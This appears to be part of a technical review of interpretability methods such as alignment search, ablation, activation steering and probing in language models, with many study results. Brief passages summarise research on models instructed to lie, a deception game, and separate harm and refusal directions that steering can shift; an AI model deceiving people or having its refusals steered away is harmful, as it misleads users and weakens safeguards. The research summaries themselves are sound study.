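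Distributed alignment search often used the planted pathway. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on planted units for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier shortcut exists.

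Distance from natural activations did not reveal these cases. On the gender task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for identifying the successes that relied on planted units. Scores below 0.5 mean those patched activations tended to be closer to natural ones than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activations change the model's decision.

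Their test of activity further downstream worked better. It forces every later perceptron neuron to stay within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for the easily detected pathways. For pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual downstream activity to the search cut the share of gender successes that went through planted units from nearly 100% to under 5%, and the success rate fell by 6 to 11 points.

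The same test on unmodified models is relevant to the dispute between Makelov and Wu. For ordinary patches, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then prevented the search from using the direction it had already found and the main component of the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still found working directions, and none of its 2,232 successes showed signs of a hidden pathway. This fits Wu and colleagues' position, since number and gender seem to be spread over more directions than those excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes on agreement appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons.

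The Qwen cases are only candidates, because later layers can compensate when neurons are held within their range, and the test may then overestimate how much the decision depended on those neurons. The test also misses failures. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. Hidden pathways that use out-of-range neurons therefore appear to be rare for standard patches on these tasks, but nobody knows how common the ones that use only unusual combinations are.

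### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search originally used rotations, which assume that the network encodes each variable linearly. The follow-up competition gained accuracy by relaxing this assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, the method can align every algorithm for a task with every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

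- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof uses the fact that, if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and store them in separate coordinates. After the exchange, the inverse map only has to return an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

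Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even when the network can't perform the task. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable was whether the giver was the first or second person named. Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with a powerful non-linear map. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and its alignment improved roughly as its accuracy on the task did.

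A flexible alignment map can learn the algorithm itself, just as Hewitt and Liang's small neural network could memorise the random tags in a control task. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear map on names that had not occurred in training, its accuracy was low. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data can find one that works on new inputs. Any map more flexible than a rotation therefore needs similar controls, namely tests on held-out names and on a random-weight version of the network.

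The theorem does not apply if the search is restricted to linear maps, but this restriction again assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between linear and non-linear maps and recommend deciding case by case. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Arad and colleagues raise a related concern about the competition's non-linear entries and ask for further checks that the variables are really in the model, although the team applied its extra network only during training.

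### Causing a behaviour and encoding a concept

Even a patch that works through the natural mechanism may not locate the concept the researcher has in mind. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared attention heads that cause a behaviour with heads that encode the underlying concept the same way across formats. The study used seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and past tenses, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

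To find the causal heads, the researchers gave the models prompts with a few examples of a relation, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". A second version broke the pattern ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?"). They patched each head's average output from the intact prompts into the broken ones and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer ("Dirty"). To find heads that encode a relation regardless of format, they compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and ranked the heads by how consistently prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs.

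The two rankings hardly overlapped. Among the top five heads in each, none were the same in any model, and among the top 20 the overlap was between zero and four. Both kinds of head were in similar layers. Adding up the outputs of the top causal heads gives what researchers call a function vector, and doing the same with the format-independent heads gives a concept vector. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly perpendicular, while concept vectors stayed much more alike. (When Opiełka and colleagues used the vectors for steering, function vectors had larger effects within a format and concept vectors transferred more consistently between formats.)

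Patching within one format might favour format-specific heads, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another. They found the same causal heads, which means those heads can carry a relation from one format to another even though their outputs look very different in each.

The evidence for the split has limits. The researchers restored one head at a time, which misses heads that work only together, as the two-head table shows. They also looked for heads that encode all seven relations, which could exclude a head that encodes only antonyms, even if it does so perfectly. They suggest that the concept heads might recognise the relation while the causal heads carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup, but their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

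The near-perpendicular function vectors may also exaggerate the difference. If format accounts for most of a head's output, two outputs can be almost perpendicular even though both contain the same smaller component for "antonym". That shared component could be why the patch works across formats. Subtracting each format's average output before comparing the relations would test this.

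## Adding and removing the direction

When researchers swap activations between the members of a pair, the pair itself sets the size of the change. A direction can be applied to any input, with or without a partner, but then the researcher has to decide how far to push. There are two operations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, and ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v:

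steering: h′ = h + a·v

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

Here v has length 1 and a is the steering strength. Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the score v · h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Steering shifts every input by the same amount, while the amount ablation removes depends on the input's score. The ablation formula subtracts the wrong amount if v doesn't have length 1. With (3, 4), which points the same way, it would subtract 10 × (3, 4) = (30, 40). Dividing by the squared length, 25, corrects this.

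### What success and failure show

If adding a plural direction to the model's activations on "The man in the park" makes it write "are", the direction can change the verb. But the model may not normally use that direction for agreement. Adding a large amount of it can affect the verb through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary sentences, or simply make the word "are" more likely.

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations' component along the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied this test to responses that "derail", using one direction fitted to each half of the items. Ablating the first direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9, and ablating the second reduced it from 23 to 5. Ablating random directions instead left 19 and 23 responses derailed. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result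 didn't depend much on which half of the items they came from.

An ablation is informative only if the model shows the relevant behaviour beforehand. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), removing "pain" directions did not change behaviour in 24 of 25 models. But the models showed no distress on neutral prompts even before the ablation, so the null result is weak evidence about whether the directions matter.

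### When the property survives its removal

Redundancy is the main reason to distrust a null result from ablation. Jiang (2026) gives a minimal example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose the network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Ablating that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the later layers also use the second entry, the behaviour persists and y appears unnecessary.

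Jiang found the same pattern in small networks that track the state of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. In one network, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a refitted probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. Jiang therefore kept removing directions, fitting a new probe each time, until no probe beat chance or the total reached 100 directions. On the odd-or-even task and a second task, combining permutations, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

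Removing random subspaces of the same size is an essential control because removing many dimensions damages performance regardless of what those dimensions encode. On a bracket-counting task, the procedure removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%.

In one run, after 23 removals, a new probe on the odd-or-even task scored 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network performed as well as before. This is evidence that the network did not need the removed directions, although it could still have encoded the answer in a nonlinear form.

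Jiang's directions came from logistic regression. In the two-entry example, a difference of means would have worked better, since it points along (1, 1) and ablating it leaves (0, 0). But even that can't remove copies of the property at other token positions or stop later layers from recomputing it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes such recomputation in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Ablating one concept direction in the second loop left all 42 answers intact because later loops restored the content, while ablating ten directions there left only 6 intact.

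### Ablation is also a push

Ablating a direction sets the score along it to 0, which may be far from any value the network normally produces. For example, if true statements score 5 and false ones score 3, ablation sets both to 0, well below the score for false statements.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with the pair's own scores. If m is the midpoint between the two members, the dose is

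(new score − m) / (original score − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the input unchanged, −1 moves it to its partner's score, and 0 moves it to the midpoint. In the example, ablation gives the true statement a dose of (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4 and the false one (0 − 4)/(3 − 4) = +4, so both end up looking extremely false. Replacing the score with the average over a balanced dataset gives a dose near 0 for the typical pair, but the dose can still be large for pairs whose scores are close together.

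The same scale offers an explanation for self-repair, in which later parts of a network seem to compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer led another to make up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect across several models and described it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues studied true and false statements that differ in a single fact. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much 81 later units contributed:

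contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units and negative for 52 of those. A unit with a negative slope already opposes the signal in normal runs, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. This looks like a repair, although nothing new has switched on. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between, depending on the model. The 81 units were chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and the study covers only one task, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

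Pairs also provide a natural unit for steering. If v is the difference of means at its original length, a = 1 moves the average singular sentence to the plural average, and a = 5 moves it far outside the natural range.

### Strength, side effects and controls

A single strength says little, because the effect of steering can rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why, using a simplified model in which each token's logit changes at a constant rate as the strength grows. If token z has probability p and its logit changes at rate M, then

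dp/da = p(M − M̄)

where M̄ is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability to tokens with high rates, so M̄ keeps rising. The probability of "are" goes up while its rate is above the average and comes down once some other token with a higher rate takes over. Most tokens therefore have a peak, and those outside the target concept reach theirs first. The probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. A drop in one target word at high strength is therefore no sign that the direction is wrong, and a good test covers many strengths, in both directions, starting from small ones.

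Pushing activations along random directions shows how much effect any push would have, provided that the pushes are equally long. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) did not meet this condition in its empathy experiments. It set the strength of each push in standard deviations of the activations' scores along that direction. Activations vary more along the empathy directions than along random ones, so the random pushes were shorter.

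Even equal length may be too easy a control, since later layers ignore most random directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added a stricter one: random directions scaled until they disturbed next-word predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The study steered four chat models along differences of means for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and hallucination. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer and then the most effective strength that kept losses on three tests of knowledge, science and common sense within a budget. The settings were then frozen and tried on new data:

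| Permitted loss | Cases with any usable strength (of 56) | Cases that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

At the tightest budget, the behaviour still shifted as intended in 23 of the 24 cases, so most of the failures occurred because the other abilities declined too much. Some of these failures may be statistical noise, because the test required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the budget.

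The real directions changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random controls changed it by almost nothing. The controls' near-zero average is partly to be expected, since a random direction raises a behaviour about as often as it lowers it. Comparing the real directions with the spread of the controls is more informative, but Raj treats that comparison as descriptive because there were only 20 control directions of each kind per setting.

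The budget also limited losses only in the abilities it covered. With a permitted loss of 3 points, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Steering one behaviour also changed others, and the angle between their directions did not predict by how much. When the models wrote free text, an AI judge scored hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Since both directions had the same effect, the steering was not controlling hallucination. For a plural direction, the equivalent check is that the verb changes number while its tense and the facts in the sentence stay the same.

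### A case of perfect detection and poor control

A direction that passes every detection test can still be poor at controlling behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., June 2026) compared two behaviours in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google chat model with 26 layers.

The researchers used output format as a positive control, because the model always wrapped its answer in code-fence marks when asked for data in JSON. They took the stored output vector for an opening brace, subtracted the one for the fence mark, and added the result to the activation at layers 20 to 25. This removed the fences from every answer, even though the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. The same direction could also be used to detect whether a fence was coming. None of 100 random directions of equal length had any effect, nor did 10 directions from irrelevant pairs of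 tokens.

The other behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist. The researchers wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering with the difference of means made the model invent more answers instead of fewer. The researchers built a second detection direction by subtracting the output vectors of confident openings such as "The" from those of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". This direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

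Galeone and colleagues compared an intervention direction built from words such as "No" and "cannot" with the cautious-openings direction and the difference of means. The cosine similarities were 0.12 and −0.06, respectively. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of unrelated directions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Across four models from three families, the similarity with the cautious-openings direction stayed between 0.12 and 0.20.

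The paper's results show that this cosine can't be used to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined to answer every question about an invented thing. For format, which is easy to steer, a difference of means was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. The two detection directions for invented things had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to use in the comparison.

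They also turned the cautious-openings direction 15 degrees towards the intervention direction. On new questions, steering with the turned direction raised the share that the model declined from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. These figures compare steering with no steering, so they don't show whether the turn itself helped. In an earlier trial, the model declined 17 of 20 questions about invented things without the turn and 18 with it.

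The successful directions come from output vectors and act in the last few layers, where they directly favour particular words. The comparison is therefore partly between detecting a property and pushing the model towards an answer. Still, the difference of means did fail, which isn't unusual. In the deception game that Jayabahu studied, a probe detected the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction by up to 8.6% of the typical activation length never produced a truthful answer to a rival in 1,000 trials at each strength.

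### Why a readable direction may not steer

One possible explanation is that later layers hardly respond to the direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

J is a matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor is large if the push changes the logits a lot. The second equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.03 when P is 0.001. The third is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

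In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the later layers responded mainly to 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Across 50 concepts, steering was 84% less effective when the first factor was low and 95% less effective when the second was low. When the third was low, steering could suppress the concept. So steering can fail because of the prompt, if the concept has almost no chance of coming up there.

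Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to directions that the later layers respond to. Steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently include much that doesn't affect later layers. An informal study on a research forum, with preliminary results from three models, adds some support. Pushes along contrast directions, such as English to Mandarin, could be much smaller than pushes along random directions or most dictionary features and still change late activations.

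Another explanation is that the direction is a filter rather than a pattern, so it detects the property well but doesn't match how the property shifts the activation. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that later layers responded 26% more strongly to differences of means than to probe directions. A second informal forum study, which proposes ablation as a necessity check for probes, found a similar difference between the two for sycophancy in a Llama 3 model. Both a difference of means and a logistic regression direction could detect and steer the behaviour, but only ablating the difference of means reduced it. The result was the opposite for another behaviour in a different model, apparently because a nuisance variable had affected the difference of means. Steering with both directions is an easy way to test this explanation.

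That explanation doesn't account for the failure in Gemma, because the direction that backfired there was a difference of means. A leak is more plausible. Galeone and colleagues suspect that the direction captured differences in how the prompts were built.

The network may also hold several copies of the property, in which case steering one leaves the others in conflict with it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a direction that reliably changes the language a model writes in, although removing it doesn't fully erase the language's identity. Refitting a probe after ablation, as Jiang did, reveals other copies in the same activation, and steering at several layers or positions can reach copies elsewhere.

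Some directions fail because they overlap with computation the task requires. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, 88% of the contrast signal for one kind of error overlapped with computation the model needed for answering. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The probe's confidence on a question also did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

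### Gradients for steering, activations for detection

If reading and steering favour different directions, it makes sense to build those directions differently. Drechsel and Herbold tested this in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (September 2026), using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They extracted directions from three kinds of data: activations, gradients of the prediction error with respect to the activations, and gradients of that error with respect to the model's weights. For each kind, they extracted one direction by averaging paired differences and another by training a small network, for six methods in total.

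Their pairs share a context and differ in the next word, such as "he" or "she". For such a pair, the difference between the two activation gradients simplifies. The prediction error is the negative log-probability of the word, and subtracting one error from the other leaves only the difference between the two logits. Up to its sign, the averaged direction is therefore

g = average of ∇ₕ(logit of "she" − logit of "he")

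where ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activation. For a small push of fixed length, no direction raises the average logit difference faster.

Averaged activation differences were best for detection, but gradient methods changed the output most. Weight gradients had the largest effect, and the direction from activation gradients had about twice the effect of the one from activations. Dictionary features had the smallest effect on average. The comparison used only intervention strengths that kept a general language modelling score at 99% or more of its original value, so the larger effects didn't come from damaging the model's general performance.

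The tasks put activations at a disadvantage, as Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge. The two texts are identical before the pronoun, so their activations are too. The activation method therefore has to record at the pronoun, but steering has to act before it. Gradients are available at the earlier position. The problem wouldn't arise for pairs like "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", whose activations already differ before the verb. When the researchers selected dictionary features before the pronoun, the features' average effect rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, so timing is probably not the whole explanation. The advantage of activation gradients also largely disappeared when the method used all layers instead of selecting one.

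The evaluation measured the probability of the next word, which is almost exactly what the gradient direction is built to change, so the direction works well for steering the next word. But the gradient method would find a direction that favours "she" over "he" even in a network whose only representation of gender was the choice of pronoun.

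## Separating an internal feature from the coming output

A direction that raises the probability of "she" relative to "he" does not necessarily represent gender, and the same doubt applies to most directions recorded just before a model answers. Suppose the prompt asks "Is the subject of this sentence plural?" and the researcher records activations at the last token. A competent model will output "yes" after the plural sentences and "no" after the singular ones. The difference between the two groups' activations therefore reflects both the subject's number and the coming answer, and a probe can score perfectly by using only the answer. Testing with new nouns and wordings won't expose the mistake, because the answer still matches the property. Steering won't expose it either, because a direction that represents only the coming "yes" can also make the model output "yes".

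### Balancing the answers

The coming answer is a nuisance variable, so it leaks into a difference of means like any other. The direction is again v + (p₁ − p₀)u, where u now stands for answering "A" instead of "B", and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positives and negatives that the model answers with "A". At the last token u is likely to be long, because the model predicts the answer there. If u is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the leak depends on the imbalance as follows:

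| Positives answered "A" | Negatives answered "A" | Answer's share of the direction's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 76% |
| 60% | 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

The usual remedy is to swap the options in half of the prompts, so that "plural" is A as often as B. But the shares in the formula are shares of the model's answers, and these can still differ when the answer key is balanced. Suppose a model gets every plural sentence right, and so answers "A" for half of them, but is uncertain about singular sentences and always answers "A" for those. Then p₁ is 0.5, p₀ is 1, and the direction contains −0.5u.

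Swapping the answer options to balance the letters removes only the letter from the contrast. The contrast could still include the verdict "plural", which a model could compute before selecting the matching letter. With yes-or-no answers, reversing the question in half of the prompts ("Is the subject singular?") separates "yes" from "plural".

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found signs of this problem in directions derived from multiple-choice pairs. Models were easier to steer towards the positive option when a particular letter marked it. That letter was B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness, so an adjustment that helps with one dataset could make the problem worse in another.

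### When the model's answers define the classes

Some researchers deliberately sort activations by the model's answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises, and the paper counts it as plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. People tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and so do language models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised all the valid syllogisms with plausible conclusions as valid, but only 61% of those with implausible conclusions.

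To explain why language models conflate validity with plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for "valid" at the last token before the answer. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way for "true", using a task about single statements. In the two main models, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while the similarities between "valid" and the directions from two control tasks lay between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction in late layers flipped judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction flipped judgements of plausibility. They conclude that the models conflate the two concepts because their representations of them are similar.

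The researchers defined the classes by the model's answers because they wanted its own "beliefs", so the validity direction separates "about to answer valid" from "about to answer invalid". This direction could represent a judgement about logic, a more general approval that "valid" and "true" share, or little more than the choice of word. The control tasks rule out the possibility that any two-way choice produces the overlap. One control task used harmless and harmful requests. Since "harmless" is also a favourable verdict, this counts somewhat against general approval, although "valid" and "true" are much closer in meaning to each other than to "harmless".

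Sorting by answers also mixes plausibility into the validity direction. By the correct labels, plausible conclusions are equally common among valid and invalid syllogisms. When the syllogisms are sorted by the answers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, plausible conclusions make up about 70% of the "valid" group and 35% of the "invalid" group, as estimated from the published accuracies. So p₁ − p₀ for plausibility rises from 0 to about 0.35, and it rises further as the model's bias grows. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that models and prompts with more similar validity and plausibility directions also show more bias. Sorting may explain part of that correlation but not all of it, because when the models wrote out their reasoning, the bias fell sharply but the similarity did not change significantly.

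The data would allow a cleaner comparison. The model answered "valid" for about a third of the invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions. Comparing those with valid syllogisms that also have plausible conclusions, and that the model also answered "valid" for, would vary validity while keeping the answer and plausibility fixed.

### One answer for every input

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of 600 proofs, each once with the true conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model did the task badly, answering "YES" all 1,200 times. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of proof it had not seen in training. The probe can't have been detecting the model's output word, because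 that word was always the same.

A model's output probabilities can vary even when it always gives the same answer. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit of "NO" from that of "YES" and found that this margin alone ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was higher for valid conclusions but positive for valid and invalid ones alike, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the decision threshold on the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output, and the probe added only 0.076 to the margin's AUROC, or 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

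Any claim that activations contain information beyond the coming output needs the output probabilities as a baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats this as a general problem of measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. The simplest method scores one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracts. The difference can mislead if the activations and the baseline each contain information the other lacks. A safer method is to train one probe on the logits and a second on the logits plus the activations, then report how much the second improves on the first.

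Wrong answers also help separate an internal feature from the coming output. The 4-billion-parameter model in the same study made 82 errors. A probe that only read the coming answer would have been wrong on all of them, but the study's probe was right on 63%.

Even when the coming answer is ruled out as an explanation, the probe may be reading something other than validity. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, which are needed to judge validity, presumably because many of the edited conclusions sound less plausible. For edits that only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the figure was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which plausibility can't help. An ant makes a few moves on a grid, and the model has to check its final position. For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.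 For longer paths both were close to chance, so the probe doesn't succeed where the model lacks the knowledge.

*Inside-Out* (2025), an earlier study of factual questions, found more information in the models' activations than their outputs showed. A probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than every output-based score did, in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The average advantage was 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. Because the comparison measures ranking, a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap. Recalling a fact and checking an argument may differ in how much of the model's internal information reaches the output.

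### Emotion and intonation in speech

Speech offers minimal pairs that text can't, because a speaker can say the same words as a question or a statement, or sound happy or sad. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four models that take speech as input. They compared each model's answers with two text conditions, one with only the transcript and one that also stated the intonation or emotion. The measure was how far the audio moved the model from the first condition to the second:

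(audio − transcript only) / (transcript with cue − transcript only)

For questions and statements, three models covered 30% to 36% of this distance. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, covered none of it and answered "statement" for every clip, although a linear probe separated questions from statements perfectly. The contrast could be decoded from late layers in eight of the 11 combinations of model and recordings, and in seven of those eight, the answers reflected it only partly.

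Their main test of decodability was the logit lens, applied to words such as "question" and "statement". It therefore measures a tendency towards an answer, some layers before the output. A model could pass this test and still always say "statement" because of a threshold problem like the one in Qwen3-0.6B. The steering results also fit this interpretation. Adding the "angry" direction raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised from 37% to 100%, but strong steering also made models mislabel clips from the other class.

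A companion study separates these possibilities. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models to choose among happy, sad, angry and neutral, and rotated the emotions through the four answer positions. They then compared the accuracy of the model's answer, of the best linear rule for the four options' logits, and of a linear probe on the whole activation at the same token. The table shows four of the ten combinations, all on one collection of acted speech, in per cent (guessing gives about 25%):

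| Model | Model's answer | Best rule for the logits | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |

The gap between the first and second columns comes from a poor decision rule, and the gap between the second and third comes from information that the options' logits lack. Most of Qwen2-Audio's shortfall is due to the decision rule, while most of Phi-4-MM's is due to missing information. Over all ten combinations, the probe beat the models' answers by 27.8 points on average, of which 9.7 came from the decision rule and 18.1 from missing information. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain options, without using any labels, improved its answers in all ten cases, by 1 to 14 points.

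To test whether the models use the information outside the logits, Peng and Nuchged swapped parts of the activation between recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions. Swapping the four directions that set the options' logits changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did. Swapping the four most informative directions outside them never added more than 2.1 points. This suggests that the models don't use the outside information, but the swap was made in a single layer, and a late swap can miss information that the model has already passed on. In the one case they tested at several depths, the outside directions had their largest effect in the middle of the network.

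### The same property with different answers

The reverse design keeps the property fixed and changes the output the model should give. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction derived from the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues raise this question about activations at the last token in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. One of their tasks asks for the answer "Certainly" or "No", and is worded so that a model that finds the request harmful has to begin with "Certainly", which normally opens a compliant reply. They found distinct directions for harm and refusal. Steering along the harm direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgement of harm. Even without steering, a model may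 internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

Telling a model to lie also separates the truth of a statement from the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly and decomposed a published truth probe into dictionary features. They ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top 100 of each list had only 12 in common. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%.

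In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features therefore seem to promote the word "True", whether or not the statement is true. If they had represented the statement's truth, and the model inverted it to lie, removing them should have produced more "True" answers. The evidence isn't clean, because the model still answered correctly 40% of the time and so was not inverting consistently.

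### Recording before the answer

Recording activations in the text before the question separates a feature from the coming output only if several different questions could follow that text and the model can't predict which one will. Otherwise, the activations may already reflect the coming answer. For example, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions themselves. It used activations at tokens of the question, before the answer, to compute a difference of means for the position the right answer would take.

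Rhyming couplets are useful for studying early preparation because the first line limits how the second can end. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, took first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," patched in an activation from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Patching at the last word of the first line was effective in most models. In the Qwen3 family, the rate at the best layer rose with each increase in size, from 0.48 at 4 billion parameters to 0.74 at 32 billion, but with only five word pairs, the confidence intervals for these two models overlap (0.25 to 0.72 and 0.55 to 0.93). In the Llama-3 family, the rate was already 0.91 at 3 billion parameters and slightly lower in larger models.

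These patches are weak evidence of planning. Replacing the activation at "fright" in an early layer has much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that doesn't plan, and only looks back at the word when it needs a rhyme, would respond in the same way. Patching at the line break after it is a better test, since the line break is not a rhyming word. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in many models, and did so better in larger ones. But patching there worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, with a rate of 0.63. In the others, the information was present at the line break, but the models took the rhyme from the word itself.

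### Poised to be said

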